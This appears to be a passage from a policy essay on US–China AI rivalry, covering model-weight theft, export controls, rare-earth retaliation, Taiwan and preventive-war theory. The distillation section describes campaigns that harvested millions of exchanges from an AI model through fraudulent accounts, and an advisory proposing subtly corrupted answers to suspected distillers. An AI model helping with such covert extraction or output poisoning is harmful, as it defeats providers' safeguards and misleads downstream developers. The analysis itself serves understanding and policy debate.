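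Stealing a model's weights would not give the thief the victim's compute. With a tenth of the victim's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies of the model. The thief would also lack the training data, the records of failed experiments, and the staff who know what to do when a training run goes wrong. Once the victim trained a better model, the thief would have to break in again or build on what it had.

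Research methods are even easier to carry and may stay useful for longer. An idea that halves the cost of training might fit on one page and work for several generations of models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. However, a copied method may depend on details nobody wrote down, and one that works on Nvidia chips may need many changes to work on Huawei's.

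A RAND study cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. A centralised project could bring that help, but it would also put a country's best models and methods in one place, where an attacker could steal them all in a single intrusion.

Most American discussion is about Chinese theft, but in a CNAS study Jacob Stokes argues that Washington should also be ready to steal AGI from China. He says China's alleged history of stealing American technology would justify this, but admits that American intelligence has for decades not been organised to collect technological secrets. Recruiting a spy inside a Chinese laboratory could take years, so Washington would have to start long before it knew whether China was ahead. Washington would need spies much less if Chinese companies kept publishing their models'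 weights, though a company that had automated its research would have a strong reason to stop.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They paid for each American answer only once and could then reuse it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes this project and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from universities into industry.

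AI companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, which is legitimate. The dispute is about companies that secretly collect answers from a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

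The alleged campaigns soon grew much larger. WDEZ, an American radio station, carried a report in September that Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba alone more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day.

Anthropic said that the February campaigns targeted coding, tool use and the ability to carry out long tasks. AI research requires all three, so distillation could help a Chinese laboratory begin to automate its work. But distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and it cannot be used on models that American laboratories reserve for their own researchers. A Chinese competitor would also learn little from it about how the Americans organised their research.

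Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. It helps much less with pre-training, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes huge amounts of compute. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

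Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation has helped them. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the companies' operations disagreed and said better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to its architecture.

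The best evidence that distillation matters is that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, according to one of Reuters' anonymous sources. This suggests that Zhipu had been relying to some extent on answers from American models. But the company still released GLM-5.4 that month, and it claims that a new design lets that model match others about three times its size or more.

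### Accusations and replies

The dispute began with complaints from companies and soon involved both governments. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns".

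In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that China's progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). The Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Prothom Alo, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

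The two sides sounded somewhat less hostile in private. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers later asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, according to a source quoted by The Straits Times.

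On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting capabilities from American models. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies said of the Chinese state's role only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing encourages distillation for industrial uses, but Reuters found no government document instructing companies to distil American models.

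The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Washington had threatened to put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, but had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

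Much of the American evidence comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, but outsiders cannot check most of this. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urges policymakers to disrupt Chinese distillation and restrict Chinese laboratories' compute so that democracies can gain a commanding lead. The allegations may well be true, but Beijing can cite that essay as evidence that the company wants to hold China back.

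### How catching up can lead to conflict

A government may start a crash programme to avoid falling behind, while its rival sees a bid for dominance. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz warns that an American project on the commission's model could cause the race it was meant to win. He cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. A Chinese crash programme could alarm Washington even more, because American analysts would see chips and researchers being moved to a secret project without knowing what it had achieved.

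Catching up may not end the race. Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and both countries had tested thermonuclear devices by the end of 1953. Mateusz expects something similar if neither side can get a decisive advantage from AI. Both could spend enormous sums and end up in a standoff like the nuclear one, with more dangerous weapons than before.

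Hurrying also makes accidents more likely. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a leader with a large advantage can spend time on safety, and that spying reduces this advantage and makes the competitors more hostile to each other. A laboratory that stole an advanced model may be taking an even greater risk, because it would lack the people who had spent months learning how the model misbehaves and might have to run it without its makers' monitoring systems.

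Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised American project have a board with the legal power to block new training runs, and that both technical staff and leaders be able to order an emergency pause. She also wants to limit the authority of automated researchers. These rules would reduce the risk of an accident, but they would be hardest to follow when they were most needed, because every pause would give the rival time to catch up.

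Theft is also hard to distinguish from sabotage. Suppose Anthropic finds Chinese hackers in the network where it trains its models. They may have come to copy the weights, but the same access might let them corrupt the training data or plant code that wrecks a later run. A well-designed system can let someone read a file without being able to change it, but intruders usually try to get as much access as they can. The company might have to stop training for weeks to check for tampering, so even theft alone could delay its work as much as sabotage.

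Investigators can sometimes infer a hacker's purpose from the target. In 2024 American agencies concluded that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure, partly because its targets did not fit ordinary espionage. Beijing denied any involvement. The target would be little help in a hack of an AI laboratory, because a spy and a saboteur would both go after the weights and the training code. Beijing would face the same problem if it found American hackers in Zhipu's network, particularly if it knew that a Washington think tank had recommended preparing to steal Chinese AGI.

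Some defences against copying could look like sabotage too. In their September advisory, the three American agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, without telling them. A Chinese laboratory that trained on those answers could waste months and a great deal of scarce compute on a model that did not work properly. Washington could reasonably say that the laboratory should not have taken the answers, but Beijing could reply that the American government had advised companies to secretly damage Chinese AI.

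## Export controls and retaliation

A government that cannot copy its rival's AI can try to slow its rival's progress. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American factories need. Both governments already have these controls, so if either thought the other had automated AI research, it would probably tighten them first.

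### Why chips matter more once AI does the research

A laboratory uses chips to train models and test ideas. Once it automates its research, it also needs them to run its researchers. Suppose a ban leaves a Chinese laboratory with half the chips it would otherwise have had. If it has 500 human researchers, it keeps all of them, and they can spend more time choosing which experiments to run. If its researchers are AI agents, it can run only half as many agents and half as many experiments, so it has no extra thinking to make up for the missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried and failed to settle how well thinking can replace experiments, but that question would matter much less once research was automated.

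Paul Triolo, a consultant who opposes the controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American officials in 2025 already saw Nvidia's H20, a chip suited to running trained models, as the last hardware chokepoint. AI agents need many such chips.

But a ban on sales takes time to work, because a laboratory keeps the chips it already owns. If a laboratory has 100,000 chips and planned to add another 100,000 over the next year, a complete ban leaves it 20% short of its plan after three months and 50% short after a year. During that year, its researchers might find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, which would make up for the whole shortfall.

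### The American controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from many of the tools for making them. It then updated the controls every year until December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The 2023 update changed the performance limits, and the 2024 one added Chinese companies from across the chip industry to the Entity List. The rules also covered some foreign products made with American technology, which affected the Netherlands and Japan, the source of much of the best chipmaking equipment.

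Days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. The rule exempted some allies, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and Nvidia called the plan "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

Trump's policy has changed several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, but his administration banned its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions of the rule that followed in January. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many H200s to China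 and Macau as it shipped to American customers. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and they incurred a 25% tariff on the way to China.

For months, hardly any H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales of H200s and related chips to China then rose, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The administration had never allowed Nvidia to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips.

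It was also difficult to identify buyers under the licensing system. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer whose registered address was an empty building and whose owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions.

### The November rule and the bills in Congress

Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips anywhere in the world, but it could rent them in a foreign data centre without one. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give Chinese companies more than a set threshold of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS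 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. A leading laboratory might train a model on more than a hundred times as many, so the limit covers any serious attempt to train a frontier model abroad.

The rule also affects chips that are already installed. A data centre must get permission before renting out more than the limit, and one that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get it. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, is exempt. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the US government suspects that some of these chips end up in China.

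Congress wants to go further. Its members had been working on three bills for months when a scandal at Nvidia gave them new support. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of smuggling chips to China. Beijing rejects the claim that she was a Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the pressure that followed to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to do so. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three will probably become law:

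- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and add further limits on remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing where they are.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking tools as tightly as the United States does.

### China's replies

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them. In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in powerful magnets for electric cars and missiles.

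That October, Beijing added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States had long used this kind of control on semiconductors. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea and agreed to a truce, and Beijing suspended some of its controls for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions by only two months, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) report.

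| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

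Despite the truce, rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Beijing has also limited imports of the chips that Washington agreed to sell. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, but had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and worries about depending on American ones. If it expected to lose everything within a year for lack of computing power, it would probably have let the chips in.

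The day after Washington announced the November rule tightening export controls, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, the same day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill.

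Beijing may have been waiting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, and that Xi's best chance of stopping further restrictions is his relationship with Trump. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* still expect China to answer new restrictions with its own. In November, neither side was responding to evidence of an AI breakthrough, so the episode is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave in an emergency.

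### How much the controls have slowed China

Mint calls the ban on selling China the best chips one big reason American laboratories are ahead. Prices in China suggest a severe shortage. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 there in late October, roughly triple the price a year earlier. A server with the banned Blackwell chips cost about $3 million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that they could legally buy, for over $35 billion in total.

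The American controls caused only part of this shortage. Buyers in Shanghai paid triple for an H200 partly because Beijing decided to leave 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. Demand has also grown as companies use more AI agents. The price of Blackwell servers is better evidence of the controls' effect, because Washington has never allowed their sale to China, although that price partly reflects what smugglers charge for the risk.

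Chinese production is growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes the new bills. He argues that the controls created an opportunity for Chinese manufacturers. The controls probably did help, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before they existed, and its import limits also steer customers to Huawei.

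Chip counts also leave out differences in quality. The H200s in Hong Kong slightly outnumber the chips Huawei shipped in those six months, and they are probably more powerful on average. If Beijing let them in, it could add more than half a year of Huawei's output to China's computing power almost immediately. Washington would have to consider this reserve if it tried to slow a Chinese laboratory quickly.

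Measuring the total effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought freely, how many they smuggled or rented, and how much slower Huawei would have grown without them. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that a company could build a strong model despite the controls, but not what it could have built with more chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that year that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but his claim is consistent with the chip shortage.

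### What Washington could add

If American intelligence reported that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research, the president could do a lot without Congress. The Commerce Department published its November rule on a Monday, put it into force that Thursday, and asked for comments afterwards.

| American measure | New law needed? | How soon it would bite |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all licences for chip sales | No | Immediately for new shipments, but gradually for China's total computing |
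| Refuse licences for remote access | No | Within about 90 days at existing data centres, and sooner after February 2027 |
| Stop allied companies from servicing chipmaking tools | No, but the MATCH Act would force the issue | Probably months, as machines need repairs |
| Track exported chips | The Chip Security Act would require it | Up to a year after the bill passes |
| Control exports of model weights | No, but Commerce would have to write a new rule | Within days, except for weights that are already public |
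| Bar Chinese researchers from entering | No | Immediately |

Ending chip sales to China would achieve little now, since Nvidia has already stopped selling them there. Ending remote access to chips would probably do the most damage in the first few months, because it would take away computing that companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are already using. A data centre in Malaysia could ignore an American order, but it would risk losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

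Restrictions on chipmaking tools would work more slowly than a ban on American chips but, unlike the ban, would affect Huawei's production. American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese chip factories, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan still can. The MATCH Act would give their governments 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington imposed its own. The bill originally banned servicing outright, but the version attached to the defence bill only requires the companies to get American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the stricter version would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, so the Dutch government would have good reason to resist.

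Chip tracking would help enforce the other measures, but it would come too late for a sudden emergency. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government a year to require tracking. That version would also accept periodic inspections, and a company that knew when inspectors were coming could move smuggled chips beforehand. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign customers to use software that can locate their chips.

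Controls on AI models are now looser than Biden intended, because the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which had restricted exports of model weights. American companies can refuse Chinese customers on their own, but a determined customer can use a false name or a foreign subsidiary. The president also has broad power to keep foreigners out, and companies may need a licence to share controlled technology with foreign employees. But a ban on Chinese researchers would send home people who now work for American laboratories, and some of them would know what their new employers in China wanted to learn.

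### What Beijing could add

If Beijing saw an American breakthrough, it could restore its suspended mineral controls without passing a law, or let the suspensions expire in January. It could also refuse more applications for the rare-earth export licences it already requires. Shortages would appear as manufacturers used up their stocks, and could stop production at some car factories within months. The shortages would also hurt weapons makers.

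Beijing could also punish foreign companies that obey American rules. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows it to act against organisations that help carry out foreign sanctions against China. ASML might face lawsuits or lose its remaining Chinese customers if it stopped servicing its machines in China, and might lose access to American parts if it continued. Beijing could also stop Chinese AI researchers from travelling abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were already advising leading researchers not to visit the United States.

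None of this would do much to slow an American laboratory that had automated its research. Its data centres would keep running without new shipments of gallium or dysprosium, and it could probably outbid a carmaker for any scarce materials it needed. Washington can take computing away from Chinese companies within about three months, but Beijing has no equivalent measure. At most, its mineral controls can hurt Americans enough to make Washington negotiate. If Chinese leaders believed they must stop the laboratory itself, they would have to consider sabotage or an attack on the supply of chips.

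### Trade expectations and the 1941 oil embargo

Export controls could make war more likely. Liberals have long argued that trade keeps countries at peace because war would interrupt it, while realists have argued that dependence on foreign goods makes countries insecure. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the outcome depends on whether leaders expect trade to continue. A country that needs imports has good reason to stay at peace while it expects to keep getting them, but if it expects to lose them, it may decide to fight before it grows weaker.

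Suppose that, for a given country, open trade has a value of 10, losing that trade has a value of minus 20, and going to war has a value of minus 4. If its leaders think trade has a 90% chance of continuing, peace has an expected value of 7. If they think the chance is 50%, the expected value of peace falls to minus 5, which is worse than war, even if the amount of trade has not changed. An announcement that controls will tighten next year could therefore raise the risk of war before any shipments stop.

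Japan is one of Copeland's main examples. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He may have meant to let some oil through, but officials refused to release the frozen funds to pay for it, and the freeze became an embargo. Japan had been getting about 80% of its oil from the United States. Osami Nagano, the head of Japan's naval staff, told the emperor that reserves would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. Each month of waiting would leave the navy less fuel for fighting. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

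The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline, but it was not the only cause. Japan had been fighting to conquer China since 1937, and the embargo was a response to Japan's expansion.

Unlike oil, chips are not consumed when they are used, so a Chinese laboratory could continue its current work for several years if all American sales stopped tomorrow. China also makes a large and growing number of chips, while Japan had very little oil of its own. Japan could hope to capture oil wells and pump from them, but a captured chip factory would need foreign parts, software and engineers to keep working.

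Some controls resemble the oil embargo more closely. Customers lose access to rented computing as soon as the supplier cuts it off, and chipmaking machines gradually stop working without repairs. The most important similarity might be relative decline. If the United States had automated its research and China could not get enough chips to follow, China would fall further behind every month, even if its laboratories were as strong as before. Its leaders might then face a deadline like Nagano's, but be much less certain when it would arrive.

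Copeland's theory also suggests that the form of a control matters as well as its severity. Trump can loosen a Commerce Department rule whenever he likes, and he said in November that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. ChinaTalk points out that the MATCH Act would write the existing tool controls into law, so future presidents couldn't loosen them at will. That would make American policy more consistent but also make it harder for any president to offer Beijing relief in a crisis.

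Beijing's refusal of the H200s is evidence against the analogy. Japan's leaders were desperate for more oil, but China is turning down chips it could buy because it wants to depend less on the United States. By Copeland's logic, this should make war less likely, because a country loses less from a ban on something it can do without.

The theory applies to the United States too. American factories depend on Chinese rare earths, and American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If China had automated AI research and seemed likely to cut off both supplies, an American president might conclude that waiting would only make things worse.

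### Whether controls buy time

Export controls kill nobody, and a government can reverse them if its intelligence turns out to be wrong. These are important advantages over sabotage and bombing in a crisis. A president who thought there was a 17% chance that a Chinese lab had automated its research might reasonably cut off the lab's access to rented computing for six months while his agencies investigated. He could also offer to restore access in return for inspections.

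Critics reply that controls lose their effect because they push foreign companies to replace American technology. The former congressman in Townhall compares them with a law he voted for in 1998, which treated commercial satellites as munitions to keep American technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. Triolo makes a similar argument about chips and adds that the controls have blocked cooperation on AI safety. But chips are harder to copy than satellite parts, because only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The latest controls, issued in November, also did not prevent all cooperation, since Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen three days later.

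The effect of export controls on the risk of war probably depends on which country is ahead. If a Chinese laboratory had the lead, American controls would narrow the gap and give Washington less reason to escalate. If an American laboratory had the lead, as seems more likely, the same controls would widen the gap and give Beijing more reason to escalate. Controls would gain the United States time by delaying China, so Washington would have to use that time in a way that Beijing could also accept, such as negotiating limits on both sides.

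### Taiwan's chip plants

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were using those chips to approach AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. Beijing could stop American laboratories from getting new chips only by blockading Taiwan, attacking the plants, or striking the United States.

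An attack on Taiwan would take effect no faster than a ban on chip sales. American companies would keep every chip they had already installed, and if they had planned to double their computing power in a year, they would end the year with half the amount they wanted. A laboratory that had already automated its research could spend that year finding ways to use its existing chips better. An attack would therefore make more sense to prevent a breakthrough than to respond to one, but Beijing would have the least evidence of what was coming before a breakthrough happened.

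China could not expect to capture Taiwan's chip plants in working order. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan plan to disable them if China invaded, so that conquest would bring China no chips. A war would also cut off the huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips that Chinese factories import, and probably most of China's trade with rich countries. American export controls have somewhat reduced what China would lose, because Chinese AI companies already cannot buy TSMC's best chips, and tighter controls would reduce it further.

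A widening American lead in AI could make China more or less likely to attack Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would soon have weapons that could defeat any invasion, they might feel they had to attack now or give up Taiwan. Once the United States had those weapons, an attack would probably fail and so become less attractive. The most dangerous time would be before then, when Beijing expected the lead to become a military advantage but thought it could still win. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona, and as they grow, attacking Taiwan will do less harm to American AI, which gives a worried Chinese government another reason to act early.

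For now, Xi seems to be gaining more from patience over Taiwan than he would from a war. When he met Trump in Shenzhen, he urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told The Standard that China had gained strategic space on the issue. A war to slow American AI laboratories would sacrifice that gain and risk a nuclear exchange, and the laboratories might still be ahead when it ended.

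If China had the lead, it would have less reason to destroy Taiwan's chip plants and more reason to wait for its advantage to grow. But better targeting might make an invasion look easier. Washington would have a stronger motive to defend the island because it would need Taiwan's chips more to catch up. Beijing might then mistake American preparations to protect the chip supply for preparations to attack China.

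## Preventive attack in theory and in the nuclear record

Theft and export controls leave a rival's laboratories running, so a government that wanted to shut them down would need sabotage or force. No government is publicly known to have used either against an AI programme, so any judgment about whether one would has to rest on indirect evidence. That evidence comes from political scientists' theory of why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger, and from several governments' decisions about whether to attack a rival that was trying to build nuclear weapons.

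### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states should usually be able to find a bargain that leaves both better off than fighting would. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a country called Strongland that has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If they split what they are arguing about roughly 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect to win in a war, without the destruction.

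Fearon, who now doubts that AI could overcome nuclear weapons, explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that a state may misjudge its rival's strength or determination, because both sides can gain by bluffing. Another is a commitment problem, in which both states see a bargain that suits them but neither can make the other keep it.

A shift in power can create a commitment problem. Both states would like a promise that the rising state will not exploit its future strength. But as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can. It may do this even if it does not expect an invasion because, in Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

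Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same mechanism can lead to preemptive attacks and to fights over sources of power. Advanced chips are one such source. A settlement that left Beijing with fewer chips would weaken it in every later negotiation, so it might reject terms that looked fair today.

AI could make promises of restraint even harder to believe than usual. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might reassure its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that would restrain Washington now, such as the loss of trade, might seem trivial after years of explosive economic growth. Intentions can also change, because presidents leave office and a government with modest aims might become more ambitious once it could dominate everyone else. Beijing would have the same difficulty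 reassuring Washington if China were ahead.

### A worked case

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as the benefits of controlling trade and territory. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so keeping the whole prize forever is worth 10. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize forever, and the war costs the declining state 0.1 a year from then on.

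For the declining state, attacking today is worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 4.

If it does not attack, the most the rising state can offer it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. If the rising state's chance of winning has grown to *p*, that is 0.9 − *p* a year, which is worth 9 × (0.9 − *p*) today. So attacking pays when

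4 > 1 + 9 × (0.9 − *p*)

which is true once *p* is above about 0.57.

A rise of only seven percentage points is enough to cause a war because the declining state would lose a little every year from then on, while the rising state can give it at most one year's prize before the shift. Both would be better off if the rising state could bind itself to keep sharing generously, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep that promise.

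A slower shift gives the rising state more time to make concessions. In the same model, a jump in its chance of winning from 0.5 to certainty in one year would lead to war, but the same rise spread over five years could happen without one if the early steps were small enough. The rising state would have to give up the whole prize for four years and most of it in the fifth, after which it could keep everything. The declining state would get 4 in total, the same as it would have got by attacking.

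The declining state can have reason to attack without being sure that the shift is coming. Suppose its leaders think that next year the rising state will either become unbeatable or stay as it is. They would do better to attack if they thought the chance of it becoming unbeatable was more than one in six.

A government that thought there was a 17% chance its rival had automated AI research would still be well short of this threshold. Patell and Guest point out that the government may also doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, and whether the leader would use it to destroy other countries. If it gave even odds on each of those, it would put the overall danger at only about 4%. But increases in several of these estimates could add up. At 60% for all three, the danger would be about 22%, high enough to make attacking the better choice.

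### What nuclear retaliation does to the argument

The cost of war has a strange effect in this model:

| Yearly cost of war to the declining state | Attacking pays if the rising state's chance would exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 or more | Never pays |

When the cost is below 0.4, raising it hardly matters. A higher cost makes attacking today less attractive, but it also makes fighting next year less attractive, so the rising state could demand more then. At a cost of 0.4, attacking is worth only 10 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 1. The declining state can get that much without attacking by taking the whole prize this year, even if it gets nothing afterwards.

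Either country would lose far more in a nuclear war than 0.4 of the value of anything it could win. If a preventive attack would probably lead to nuclear war, the theory gives no reason to attack, however fast the rival is rising.

This conclusion assumes that the worst possible peace is worth zero. Leaders who expected the rising state to kill or enslave their people could value peace at much less than that. In the model, a war with losses of 0.6 a year would then look worthwhile once the rising state's chance exceeded about 0.62. A president or general secretary might therefore have reason to risk nuclear war if he thought his country's survival was at stake, but not if he saw the AI race as a competition for markets.

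The model also assumes that war settles the matter for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise the standard theory in *The Armed Peace* for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. This weakness is especially serious for AI, because bombing a laboratory would probably delay its work but leave the country able to start again. The attacker would bear the losses of war whether it delayed the shift or stopped it for ever. With the same discounting as before, however, a two-year delay would be worth only 19% as much as a permanent stop, and a five-year delay 41%.

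### When an attack on an AI programme would be most likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. RAND later published a version called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of the Anthropic co-founder, it considers four variables:

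- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- how much an attack would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict, or ruinous demands from a stronger rival, will come anyway

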